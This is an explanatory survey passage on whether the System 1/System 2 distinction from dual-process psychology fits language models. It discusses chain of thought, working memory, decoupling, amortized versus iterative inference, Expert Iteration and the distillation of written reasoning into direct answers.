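The calculation is a fair argument against repeated questioning, but it does not show that a language model is System 2 by nature. If the answer is a single token, the model's probability for "yes" is available after one forward pass, so a model used this way would return a decision in one pass, as Roitman's System 1 models do. He doubts that such probabilities are reliable, but that is a separate problem from speed. His classification therefore fits ways of using a model better than models themselves. Roitman makes a similar point about the terms in general, which he adopts as a "conceptual analogy" for sorting programs by how they compute.

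### What each meaning would require

The bat-and-ball problem shows how far the meanings differ. A program could qualify as System 2 in any of the following ways.

| Meaning of "System 2" | Who has used it | What it would involve in the bat-and-ball problem |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Anthony and colleagues | Trying many prices and checking each against the conditions |
| Symbolic rules | Booch and colleagues; Gronchi and Perini | Turning the problem into equations and applying the rules of algebra |
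| Causal or compositional representation | Bengio; Trappenberg | Representing the prices and the relation between them in a form that also works for unfamiliar problems |
| Long written reasoning | Li and colleagues; Jang and colleagues | Writing out steps before giving a price |
| Rewriting the prompt | Weston and Sukhbaatar | Removing irrelevant material, of which this problem has none |

One program can fit several of these descriptions. A chain of thought might try different prices or apply algebra correctly from line to line. It might instead reproduce a familiar solution without doing either, and still count as long written reasoning.

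The difference matters most for the claim that language models have moved from System 1 to System 2. If System 2 means writing more before answering, a reasoning model qualifies by design, even when its answers are wrong. Bengio's standard is much harder to meet because it depends on how well a model handles new combinations of things it has learned. Researchers cannot judge this from the length of a chain of thought and would have to test the model on problems whose combinations did not appear in its training data.

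## Conceptual arguments: do language models have the defining features?

The most precise version of the analogy likens a forward pass to Type 1 processing and a chain of thought to Type 2 processing. To judge it, we need to know which features define each type of human thinking. Psychologists disagree about this, and some deny that there are two types.

### The dispute in psychology

Dual-process theorists have published long lists of paired features, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, or associative and rule-based. In 2009, Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected that the features on each side of these lists do not always occur together. In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer used arithmetic to make a similar objection, which Evans and Stanovich quote. Six pairs of features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but if the features always went together, all thinking would fall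 under two of them.

The usual lists assign uncontrollable processes to Type 1 and intentional ones to Type 2. David Melnikoff and John Bargh found that the answer "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem has both features, according to *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a forum post about their work. The answer comes to mind uncontrollably, since no experimenter has found a way to make people think of another price first, such as 8 or 13 cents. It also comes to mind intentionally, since someone who reads the problem without meaning to solve it will not think of it. Melnikoff and Bargh conclude in *Hoist by its own petard* (2023) that System 1 and System 2 do not exist.

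Other critics think one kind of process is enough to explain reasoning. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and that belief bias is a conflict between two rules. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn propose treating reasoning as a decision in which people weigh several cues (*Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, 2023).

*The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018) replied to Melnikoff and Bargh's original critique. Evans and Stanovich, two of the co-authors, had already conceded in 2013 that the listed features often occur separately. In their view, this refutes only a theory that treats every listed feature as essential, and they know of no specific theory that does. A theorist needs only one property to distinguish two types, provided every case of one type has it and every case of the other lacks it.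 For example, birds are a distinct group even though penguins cannot fly.

If autonomy defines Type 1 processing, "10 cents" is still a Type 1 response, as long as the intention to solve the problem counts as part of its trigger. This condition is slightly awkward because Evans and Stanovich also hold that Type 1 processes do not depend on input from higher-level control, and an intention looks like such input.

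Evans and Stanovich make a stronger argument about rules. Any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so calling both types "rule-based" leaves open whether the same mechanism produces them. They also cite evidence that the mechanisms differ. Time pressure and memory loads make people less accurate on syllogisms and increase belief bias. If these conditions only made the syllogisms harder, people would guess more often, and belief bias would fall along with accuracy. Brain imaging shows activity in different regions when people answer by logic and when they answer by belief. People who solve a problem can usually explain how they did it, but Evans and Stanovich know of nobody who has given belief bias as the reason for a wrong answer.

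A single process could produce some of these results. Someone with less time to gather evidence would probably rely more on their initial beliefs, which would increase belief bias. The dispute remains open, but Evans and Stanovich's definition is precise enough to apply to a machine.

### Four uses of deliberation

People and models can also be compared by what deliberation does. In his 2023 review, De Neys names four functions: response control, response generation, justification and regulation. In the bat-and-ball problem, a person might deliberate to hold back the answer "10 cents", to work out a new answer, to find reasons for an answer they already have, or to manage their own thinking.

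A chain of thought can contain text that resembles all four. The model may reject a price it wrote earlier, solve an equation, explain why 5 cents is right, or write "let me check this another way". The resemblance is easy to establish for response generation, because the answer may first appear at the end of the working. It is harder to establish for control, because a sentence that rejects "10 cents" shows control only if the model would otherwise have given that answer. A chain that only justifies an answer the model was going to give anyway can also look just like one that produced the answer.

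### Testing the features one by one

Some of the defining features follow from how a forward pass or a chain of thought is built, so no experiment is needed to establish them. Others depend on how a trained model uses its layers and the text it generates.

| Feature | Role for Evans and Stanovich | Single forward pass | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Defines Type 1 | By construction | By construction for each pass; unclear for the whole chain |
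| Working memory | Defines Type 2 | Needs evidence | Stores steps by construction; whether the store works like working memory needs evidence |
| Decoupling | Defines Type 2 | Needs evidence | Needs evidence |
| Seriality | Correlate of Type 2 | From layer to layer, by construction | From token to token, by construction |
| Speed | Correlate of Type 1 | Fast by construction | Slower by construction |
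| Effort | Correlate of Type 2 | Roughly fixed computation | More computation by construction; strain needs evidence |
| Consciousness | Correlate of Type 2 | No agreed test | No agreed test |

**Autonomy.** Once software supplies the input, a forward pass runs through every layer, and nothing in the pass can stop it. This fits Type 1 processing well, but a pocket calculator is autonomous in the same sense, and so is every forward pass in a chain of thought. Autonomy therefore cannot distinguish a model's immediate answers from its reasoned ones.

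The input also includes instructions. If a user asks a model to translate the bat-and-ball problem into French, the right output is a French sentence, not a price. The forward pass runs automatically either way, but the response it favours depends on the task in the prompt, much as "10 cents" comes to mind only for someone who intends to solve the problem.

**Working memory.** Hagendorff and colleagues compare the growing text of a chain of thought to an external short-term memory. This is the best argument that a chain of thought resembles Type 2 processing. A model reads stored text even when it answers immediately, because the question is part of its input, but with a chain of thought it also writes to that text.

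However, a person doing sums on a notepad still needs working memory to read a figure, carry a digit and remember what to do next. If the text is the model's notepad, whatever corresponds to working memory may be inside the layers that process it. Human working memory is also small and loses its contents quickly without rehearsal, whereas a chain of thought can hold thousands of tokens, and the early ones do not fade.

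These differences do not rule out a similar function. A model may write steps that its answer does not depend on, so researchers could delete or change a step to see whether the answer changes. They could also make a model alternate between its reasoning and an unrelated list of digits, similar to the memory loads used in experiments on people. They would need to find out whether the layers of the forward pass hold and combine intermediate results. If they do, the pass has a capacity that Type 1 processing is supposed to work without.

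**Decoupling.** A model can write, "Suppose the ball costs 10 cents. Then the bat costs $1.10, and the total is $1.20, which is too much." The word "suppose" marks the price as hypothetical, and the model drops that price after checking it. Writing this text doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the supposition cannot overwrite anything the model learned.

But text can influence everything the model writes after it. Even a user's tentative guess can do this, as in Weston and Sukhbaatar's example about a politician's birthplace. A label such as "suppose" or "I think" helps only if later passes treat the labelled words differently. Researchers could test this by having a model reason from a false premise and then asking it about the facts. They would also need to run the test without a chain of thought, because a model that kept supposition and fact apart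 when answering immediately would show that decoupling does not require written steps.

**Seriality and speed.** A chain of thought is serial because each token depends on the earlier ones. A forward pass is also serial across its layers, since each layer works on the output of the previous one. Producing tokens one at a time doesn't show that a model is deliberating, because reciting a memorised poem of 200 tokens takes about as many passes as writing 200 tokens of algebra.

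A language model's speed is informative mainly when comparing two settings of the same model. At 100 tokens a second, a 200-token chain of thought takes two seconds. That is less than the three seconds people were given for "intuitive" answers in some experiments, but about 200 times as long as a single forward pass.

**Effort.** Longer chains of thought use more computation, which the operator pays for, but nothing about how they work implies the strain that people feel when they deliberate. Developers can train a model to prefer short answers, but that preference would not show that long answers are hard for it.

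Evans and Stanovich exclude consciousness from their definition because theorists disagree about what it is, and because both types of processing can have conscious and unconscious aspects. The analogy therefore does not require a language model to be conscious, or support the idea that a model is conscious of whatever it writes down.

A chain of thought is produced serially, and a longer one takes more time. Both properties are correlates of Type 2 processing, but any program that produces text in sequence has them. Evidence is still needed that the chain of thought has the features that define Type 2 processing.

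### Types, modes and settings

Evans and Stanovich say that Type 2 processing varies along a continuum from careless to careful, and they call this a difference in mode, not type. Changing a model's reasoning setting from low to high would therefore change its mode of processing. If models have two types of processing, the boundary must lie between writing no reasoning steps and writing some.

In *Commentary on De Neys (2021)*, Dewey doubts that such a definition can establish a difference in kind. Attentional control varies by degrees, so autonomous processes are just those at one end of a scale. Data cannot show how large a difference must be to count as a difference in kind.

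She suggests that dual-process theorists look for a discrete event instead. When people detect a conflict, they may recruit extra mental resources all at once, as if a signal had crossed a threshold. Type 1 processes would run before this event and Type 2 processes after it. Even then, the distinction would be worth making only if the two types of process used interestingly different algorithms. Critics could refute this account by showing that people recruit the resources gradually, or that the algorithms do not differ enough.

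A language model easily meets the requirement for a discrete event, because it either writes something before its answer or does not. But a model that writes only "Let me see" before giving a price also meets it. The requirement for different algorithms is harder to meet. Dewey illustrates the difference with the bat-and-ball problem, where subtracting a dollar from the total takes less computation than setting up and solving an equation. A chain of thought can contain either algorithm. To establish two types in models, researchers would have to show that chains regularly carry out kinds of algorithm that single passes do not.

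### Deliberation as a learned habit

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) reverse the analogy in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They explain human behaviour by supposing that people have something like a language model in the brain. A person acts by completing a pattern, in effect answering what someone like them does in such a situation. With enough practice, rules the person once had to recall explicitly become part of the network and guide behaviour automatically.

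In this theory, an intuitive answer is a short completion and deliberation is a long one. For the bat-and-ball problem, both "10 cents" and the first step of the algebra may be likely completions. The person experiences the competition between them as conflict or uncertainty, and has learned to resolve it by thinking in steps. Leibo and colleagues therefore regard deliberation as a habit and see no need for a separate System 2.

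They describe the competition as high entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution is spread. For completions with probabilities *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If a model assigns "10 cents" and the first step of the algebra a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If it assigns 0.95 to "10 cents" and 0.05 to the algebra, the entropy is only about 0.29 bits. A person in that position would feel little conflict and answer wrongly. But entropy also rises when one answer can be worded in several ways. If "5 cents", "five cents" and "$0.05" each have a probability of one third, the entropy is about 1.58 bits, although the answers agree on the price. The theory therefore needs a measure that groups completions by meaning.

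The theory explains why a memory load interferes with deliberation. Someone rehearsing digits has to keep bringing them back to mind, which interrupts the chain of steps. A practised response is short enough that the interruptions don't disrupt it. The theory also explains why longer thinking can make people more biased. In an invented example, crime fell in 200 of 300 cities with a gun ban and in 80 of 100 cities without one. A supporter of the ban may notice the 200, calculate that the rates are 67 percent and 80 percent, and then think of reasons to disregard the calculation. Leibo and colleagues point to evidence that people who are good with numbers can be better at this kind of rationalisation.

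However, the theory is partly circular as support for the analogy. It assumes that people work like language models, so it cannot be independent evidence that language models work like people. Leibo and colleagues also equate cognitive demand with the length of the sequence, but a long sequence can be easy, as when someone recites a familiar poem. They themselves argue that people can automate a long series of steps until it takes no effort.

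Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing by its load on working memory and by decoupling, which means keeping a supposition apart from one's beliefs. A learned habit can require both, so calling deliberation a habit does not rule out Type 2 processing in their sense. Leibo and colleagues' theory does challenge Evans and Stanovich's expectation that the two types engage distinct cognitive and neural systems, but that expectation is not part of the definition.

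### Purely associative minds

Philosophers have also asked whether language models make inferences at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue in *How LLMs Might Think* that if these models think, they probably think only by association. They illustrate association with a person who vomits after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, and afterwards feels sick at its smell. Learning that the fish had been poisoned will not remove the nausea, but repeatedly smelling lutefisk without getting sick might (extinction), as might pairing the smell with something pleasant (counterconditioning). An inference, by contrast, responds to reasons. Someone who concludes from wet ground that it rained will reconsider on learning that a sprinkler was on.

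Gottlieb and colleagues therefore ask what can change a model's transitions. They imagine a model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" because it was trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Training it on ordinary text weakens this link, which they classify as extinction. They classify training on people's ratings, which can discourage rude replies, as counterconditioning. Making the choice of tokens more or less random changes the output without acting on any particular transition.

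Conversation is the hardest case for them. A model told in conversation that 1 leads to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7 can work out that 4 leads to 9, and they admit that this does not look much like association. But they argue that a reason can influence a thinker only if the thinker believes it, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights, and that a conversation does not change the weights.

This is a weak argument against likening a chain of thought to Type 2 processing. Someone testing whether the ball costs 10 cents can reason from that price without believing it. Hypothetical thinking depends on this ability, so a premise can guide reasoning without becoming a lasting belief. One could also deny that beliefs have to be in the weights, since people form many beliefs that last only a minute or so.

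Even if the argument succeeds, association is not the same as Type 1 processing. Gottlieb and colleagues discuss a theory in which inferences can be fast and unconscious, and Stanovich classifies serial associative cognition as a shallow kind of Type 2 processing. A purely associative model could therefore still do something that Stanovich would count as deliberation.

### Language models as the implicit half of a mind

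Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, compares language models with people feature by feature and concludes that the models correspond to people's implicit processes, including intuition and instinct. Language models and implicit processes are both associative, rely on similarity and statistical patterns, learn from repeated experience, and often fail to follow rules rigorously. Sun also cites similarities in behaviour, such as on a test of predicting what someone with a false belief will do, where a language model was right 74.5 percent of the time and people 82.7 percent.

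He thinks explicit processes require precise symbols and rules, which language models lack. He proposes to supply these through Clarion, his computational model of the mind, which has a lower level of neural networks and an upper level of symbolic rules. Each concept in the upper level is connected to a set of features in the lower level, and the model combines the results of both levels. A language model could serve as the intuitive part of the lower level.

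Most of the features Sun lists are correlates of Type 1 processing, so they do not settle the question under Evans and Stanovich's definition. He also says that language models have no step-by-step control over their inferences. This reasonably describes a single pass, but a chain of thought at least appears to provide such control, and he does not show otherwise. His evidence of poor reasoning comes mainly from studies from 2021 to 2024, before reasoning models were common.

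Sun's argument about intuition also creates a difficulty for his argument about deliberation. Some people object that a model might only behave as if it had intuition. He replies that a system with a broad enough range of intuitive behaviour probably has intuition. By the same standard, a system with a broad enough range of deliberate behaviour probably deliberates. Sun accepts that larger models might eventually handle symbols fully, but would still want a separate symbolic component because people could inspect and control it more easily. That may be good engineering advice, but it is not a reason to deny that a chain of thought is Type 2 processing.

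### If human deliberation is also made of intuitive steps

A common objection to the analogy is that a chain of thought consists only of forward passes, so a model that writes more has only done more System 1 processing. Frankish's account of long division suggests a reply. If people deliberate by breaking a problem into parts that they can solve intuitively, human System 2 is a virtual system, produced by System 1 working on words, numerals and images. In that case, the fact that each step in a chain of thought is intuitive would not stop the whole from counting as System 2.

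On this view, intuition and deliberation differ in how their steps fit together. The account, which is still a hypothesis, also explains why deliberation occupies working memory, since a person has to hold the words or images in mind while working on them.

The reply removes an objection but does not show that models deliberate. In long division, a person uses each written figure to work out the next step. A chain of thought would have to work the same way, with each step making the next one easier and the answer depending on the results. A chain that merely accompanied the answer would not be deliberation, even if it contained the right steps. People can also draw on perception and memory between steps, and can stop to change their approach. A model may do some of this in text, but the reply does not establish that it does.

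### What a loose analogy can do

*Two of What?* (Gawronski, Sherman and Trope, 2014) separates research into which inputs produce which outputs, and under what conditions, from research into the mechanism. An analogy limited to inputs and outputs can still be useful because it suggests experiments. Researchers can give models problems with a tempting wrong answer, compare the results with those from versions without one, and check whether writing out steps helps models most on the problems where deliberation helps people. If the results match those for people, the analogy has made a correct prediction, even if people and models reach their answers differently.

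Bias and correctness do not define the two types of thinking even in people, so the System 1 / System 2 analogy does not justify treating every immediate answer from a model as a guess or every long answer as careful. Similarly, a person's ability to explain a correct answer is not evidence that a model's written reasons produced its answer.

In people, slow and serial thinking often goes with decoupling because all three depend on the same limited working memory. A model's chain of thought is slow and serial for a different reason, so we cannot infer from these two features that it also has the other features of Type 2 processing.

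## Computational models of fast and slow thinking: amortized and iterative inference

Some researchers describe fast and slow thinking as two ways of doing the same calculation. Iterative inference, the slow way, computes each answer from scratch in repeated steps. Amortized inference, the fast way, uses a mapping learned from many earlier problems, so each new problem takes little computation. This distinction is more exact than the one between deliberation and intuition because it specifies what a system calculates and when.

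### The problem that both methods solve

Inference here means working out how probable each possible explanation is, given some evidence. Call the evidence x and an explanation z. The prior, p(z), is how probable the explanation was beforehand. The likelihood, p(x|z), is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, p(z|x):

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) ÷ Σ p(x|z′) p(z′)

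The sum covers every possible explanation z′, so it soon becomes too long to calculate. *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (Dasgupta, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose patient could have any combination of N conditions. There are 2ᴺ combinations, so 30 conditions allow more than a billion.

An iterative method approximates the posterior without computing the full sum. It might draw sample explanations and count how often each occurs, or start with a rough guess and adjust it repeatedly. An amortized method trains a map, such as a neural network, directly from the evidence to the probabilities. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes the approach as investing computation in advance so that later answers come quickly. Suppose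 that training a map takes a million units of computation and each use takes 1 unit, while an iterative method takes 100 units per problem. After about 10,100 problems, the map has used less computation in total.

Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrate how amortization saves computation with a well-known picture of a Dalmatian. Most people find it extremely hard to work out what the picture shows, but once they have seen the dog, they recognise it instantly every time, evidently without repeating the original search.

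### Two objectives and the gap between them

Both methods look for a distribution q that is close to the posterior. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p) = Σ q log₂(q ÷ p), which is zero when the distributions match and grows as they move apart. An iterative method minimises it separately for each x:

q*ₓ = the q that minimises D(q(z) ‖ p(z|x))

An amortized method chooses one set of adjustable numbers, φ, for all problems:

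φ* = the φ that minimises the average over x of D(q_φ(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The average is over the training problems, so common problems affect φ more than rare ones. Neither method requires the posterior in advance, because minimising a related quantity that depends only on q, the prior and the likelihood gives the same result.

The amortization gap for a problem x is the accuracy lost by using the shared map instead of the best distribution for that problem alone:

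gap(x) = D(q_φ*(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − D(q*ₓ(z) ‖ p(z|x))

A gap can arise because the map is too small to handle every problem well, or because the new problem differs from those it was trained on.

### A worked example

Urn A holds 2 blue balls and 8 red ones, and urn B holds 8 blue and 2 red. A wheel of fortune picks urn A 90 percent of the time and urn B 10 percent. Someone spins the wheel, draws a ball from the chosen urn, and announces that it is blue. How likely is it that the ball came from urn B?

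| | Prior | Likelihood of a blue ball | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| Urn B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The posterior for urn B is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.31. The blue ball is evidence for urn B, but not enough to outweigh the prior set by the wheel.

Suppose a map was trained only on games in which the wheel picked each urn half the time. In those games, the right answer after a blue ball was always 0.8 for urns like these, so the map did not learn to take the wheel into account and gives 0.8 here too. Its divergence from the true posterior is about 0.74 bits. An iterative method could reach the posterior exactly, so all of this divergence is amortization gap.

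Weighted sampling is one such iterative method. It simulates many spins of the wheel and weights each result by the likelihood of drawing a blue ball from that urn, which is 0.2 for urn A and 0.8 for urn B. The estimated probability of urn B is its share of the total weight. If 10 spins give urn B once, the estimate is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 9 × 0.2), or 0.31. But 10 spins will often give urn B twice or not at all, so a reliable estimate needs a larger sample.

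| Spins | Usual number of times urn B comes up | Estimated probability of urn B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 100 | 7 to 13 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 970 to 1,030 | 0.30 to 0.31 |

The map will go on answering 0.8 however often anyone consults it.

### Base-rate neglect and its opposite

Psychologists call the map's mistake base-rate neglect. Dasgupta describes an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky in which people read a description of a man called Jack and estimated the probability that he was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some people were told that he came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Their average estimates barely differed, at 55 and 50 percent respectively. By Bayes' rule, someone who answers 50 percent when engineers are in the minority should answer about 84 percent when they are in the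 majority.

People also make the opposite mistake of giving too little weight to the evidence and staying too close to the prior, as they did in older experiments with bags of coloured poker chips. A theory in which intuition ignores base rates cannot explain both errors. In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) propose that people learn a map with limited capacity, which becomes most accurate for the problems they meet most often. If the evidence in those problems was usually more informative than the prior, the map will underweight the prior, and vice versa.

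They tested this on 201 people with a game like the one above. For eight rounds of ten trials, one group had informative wheels, which favoured one urn with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9, and nearly uninformative urns. The other group had informative urns and nearly uninformative wheels. Both groups then played the same test rounds. The researchers estimated the weights that people gave to the prior (a) and the likelihood (b) in the equation

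log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. The last column applies the estimated weights to the worked example, where the right answer is 0.31.

| Earlier experience | Weight on prior | Weight on likelihood | Implied answer for urn B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with informative wheels | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| People with informative urns | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
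| Simulated network with informative wheels | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Simulated network with informative urns | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Experience changed people's answers in the predicted direction, even though all the information they needed was on the screen. The change was far smaller than in the simulated network, and people with informative urns still gave the wheel considerable weight. They may have combined a learned map with some fresh calculation, or come to the experiment with a better map.

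The theory also attributes the errors to limited capacity. Dasgupta trained small networks on the problems from 15 earlier experiments. A network with two units in its middle layer underweighted the evidence much as people had, and did so more when the evidence was strong. With eight units, the error almost disappeared.

### Do people reuse earlier inferences?

A purely iterative method starts each problem from scratch, so its answer to one question should not affect its answer to the next. Gershman and Goodman tested this with a story in which an enemy tries to bribe army officers. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if his superior defects and 0.3 if his superior stays loyal. People judged whether one officer had defected, given what his two subordinates had done. They also judged whether the general at the top had defected, which required the same intermediate step and some further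 information.

When the easier question came first, people's answers to it correlated with their answers to the harder one (0.28 among 73 people). When the harder question came first, the correlation was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster, relative to a similar control question, if they had already answered the easier one. Both effects are modest, and the analysis of speed excluded about a quarter of participants because they had given the less likely answer.

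Dasgupta and three colleagues found stronger evidence of reuse in *Remembrance of Inferences Past* (2017). According to her dissertation, they asked people to imagine a scene containing, say, a table, and to estimate the probability that it also contained an object beginning with C. People gave higher estimates if the question mentioned typical examples, such as a chair or a computer, and lower ones if it mentioned atypical examples, such as a cow or a canoe. These distortions carried over to a later question that did not mention the examples. They carried over more strongly when people had to do another task during the earlier question, which suggests that people had stored a summary of their first answer instead of every example they had thought of. In a further experiment, distortions from typical examples carried over more between similar scenes than between dissimilar ones, but distortions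 from atypical examples did not detectably carry over.

This research shows that people reuse some of their earlier reasoning, but not that all fast thinking works this way. *The Bayesian Sampler* proposes that people estimate probabilities by sampling, so errors can occur without a learned map. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* found that overcautious estimates depended on how much time people had, but concluded that some other errors in causal reasoning probably have a different source. Dasgupta suggests that a learned map could supply a starting point, which sampling then improves.

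The distinction between amortized and iterative inference also does not exactly match the one between Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Sampling is iterative, but it could run automatically and unconsciously, as it might when someone searches a picture for a hidden dog. It would then not require the person to reason through a supposition in working memory.

### Other ways to draw the line

Neuroscientists distinguish model-free from model-based control. A model-free system stores an estimate of how rewarding each action has been. A model-based system uses its knowledge of the environment to work out what each action will lead to. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food, and later eats the same food away from the lever and becomes ill. A model-based rat can infer that pressing the lever will bring food it no longer wants, and stop. A model-free rat will keep pressing until further experience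 lowers the value it has stored.

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan linked these two kinds of control to different brain regions in 2005. *MTMT* (2024), a paper about prompting language models, cites their work as evidence that the brain really has dual systems. This claim goes well beyond their finding, because systems for choosing actions need not have the defining features of Type 1 and Type 2 processing. For example, an animal can use model-based control without deliberating as people do.

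Moskovitz and colleagues base *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) on compression. In their account, behaviour comes from a simple default policy and a more complicated one that is penalised for departing from it. The default should have a short description, such as "read the word". Someone asked to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour needs the more complicated policy to override the habit of reading. The account does not require the complicated policy to take more steps.

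| Account | Fast process | Slow process | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized and iterative inference | A learned map | Fresh calculation | When the system does the work |
| Model-free and model-based control | Stored values of actions | Predicted consequences | Whether the choice uses a model of the world |
| Description length | A simple default policy | A more complicated policy | How briefly one could describe the behaviour |

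These accounts can classify the same behaviour differently. A chess master who sees an unusual sacrifice at a glance is using amortized inference without looking ahead, so the first two accounts classify the move as fast. An account based on description length can classify it as slow, because the move is an exception to the usual advice about keeping one's pieces, and a policy with many such exceptions has a long description.

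*Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (Riedmiller, 2025) keeps the neuro-symbolic distinction between neural networks and symbolic programs. On that view, a language model remains System 1 no matter how much it writes. The distinction between amortized and iterative inference doesn't settle whether a language model is System 1, because a program can run a neural network once or use it repeatedly to improve an answer.

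### How slow computation becomes fast

An iterative method can supply the examples from which a map learns. Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber used to train a neural network to play the board game Hex, does this in a repeating cycle, with tree search as the "expert" and the network as the "apprentice".

The program first collects positions from games. For each position, the expert simulates many continuations and finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trains to imitate the expert's choices. The improved network helps the expert by directing the search towards promising moves, estimating which player is winning in the positions that the search reaches, or both. The expert then finds still better moves, and the cycle repeats.

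Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that a search finds strong moves in one position but learns nothing that applies to other positions, whereas a network can generalise. The same paper notes that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, also trained its network on search results. The cycle works only while the search finds better moves than the network does, which the exact rules of a board game make possible.

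Expert Iteration also suggests how a practised method could become automatic in people, as in Stanovich's continuum of learning. Deliberation would produce examples, and practising on them would build a direct mapping from problems to answers.

### Distilling written reasoning into direct answers

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with a language model in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They define System 1 as producing a response directly, and System 2 as any method that generates intermediate text first. They had Llama 2, an openly published 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, answer questions using various System 2 methods. They then discarded the intermediate text and kept only answers that were consistent across repeated attempts, so they did not need to know which answers were right. Finally, they trained the same model to give those answers directly.

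| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia questions with a misleading opinion in the prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies is better (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
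| School mathematics problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

Distillation succeeded most clearly on the judging task. Before distillation, the model's intermediate text averaged more than 2,000 tokens, while the distilled model needed only four. Its agreement with people also rose from 28.1 to 72.4 percent on a different set of questions, so it had not merely memorised verdicts.

On the last-letter task, accuracy still rose from 30 to 69.5 percent when Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own consistent direct answers, with no System 2 method involved, so much of the gain came from practising the task and filtering out unreliable answers. In the trivia task, the "direct" answers averaged 165 tokens before distillation. Answers of that length could include reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate a single forward pass.

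Distillation failed completely on the mathematics problems. Bad training examples cannot be the whole explanation, because about 57 percent of the answers in the training set were correct. Each problem requires a different chain of calculations, and the model evidently did not learn to do them without writing. More examples or a larger network might have helped, or the problems might need more steps than one pass allows, a possibility studied in mathematical work on these networks. Yu and colleagues mention another method, which removes the written steps gradually during training. It works much better than removing them all at once, but still performs worse than writing them out.

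Direct answers can also improve without deliberate distillation. The larger OLMo3 model's preferences on the bat-and-ball problem, for example, improved during ordinary training. Developers also use "distillation" in another sense, to mean training a smaller model to write out a larger model's reasoning. DeepSeek did this in 2025 with reasoning written by R1, and the smaller models' answers still depended on written chains of thought.

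### How well the distinction fits language models

A forward pass fits amortized inference well. During pretraining on a huge body of text, a model learns one set of weights for predicting the next token in every kind of document. Afterwards, it makes each prediction with a roughly fixed amount of computation. The layers within a pass could still refine an answer step by step, but researchers can only find out whether they do by examining the model's internals.

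Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the most probable text is not always true. If most people who wrote about a puzzle got it wrong, a perfect predictor of their writing would give the wrong answer a high probability. Its amortization gap would be zero, because it would match the distribution it was trained to match, but its direct answer could still be wrong.

It is harder to classify a chain of thought. Producing one takes many steps, but each step is another amortized prediction. Let s be a written chain and y the final answer. The probability that the model gives answer y to question x is

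q(y|x) = Σ q(s|x) q(y|x, s)

where the sum covers all the chains that the model might write. Sampling many chains and counting their answers gives an increasingly accurate estimate of q(y|x). But q(y|x) describes the model's own tendencies, which can differ from the true posterior.

Suppose 60 percent of a model's chains for the bat-and-ball problem end in "10 cents" and 40 percent in the correct answer, "5 cents". A majority vote is then right 35 percent of the time with three chains and only about 2 percent with 101, so the extra computation makes a wrong answer more likely. Voting helps when correct chains outnumber those that share any one mistake, as they often did in Yu and colleagues' mathematics test. The original model's accuracy there rose from 52.8 percent with one chain to 57.5 percent with five and 59.4 percent with ten.

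Weighted sampling avoids this problem because it corrects for where its samples come from. In the urn example, the wheel picks urn A nine times as often as urn B, and the likelihood weights adjust the result towards the posterior. A chain of thought has no built-in correction of this kind. Writing more may correct a mistake or build on it, and Yu and colleagues note that recovering from an incorrect step is difficult once a model has written it down.

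The model can supply the missing correction by checking each proposed price against the bat-and-ball problem. The answer "10 cents" fails because a one-dollar bat costs only 90 cents more than a 10-cent ball. Rejecting every chain that fails this check is like giving it a weight of zero, so the correct answer wins even if only a minority of chains propose it. The model also uses amortized prediction for this check, but the subtraction is easier to predict than the price itself. A chain of thought therefore comes closest to iterative inference when its steps test and revise earlier ones, and length alone does not make it iterative.

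### Predictions that the usual wording does not make

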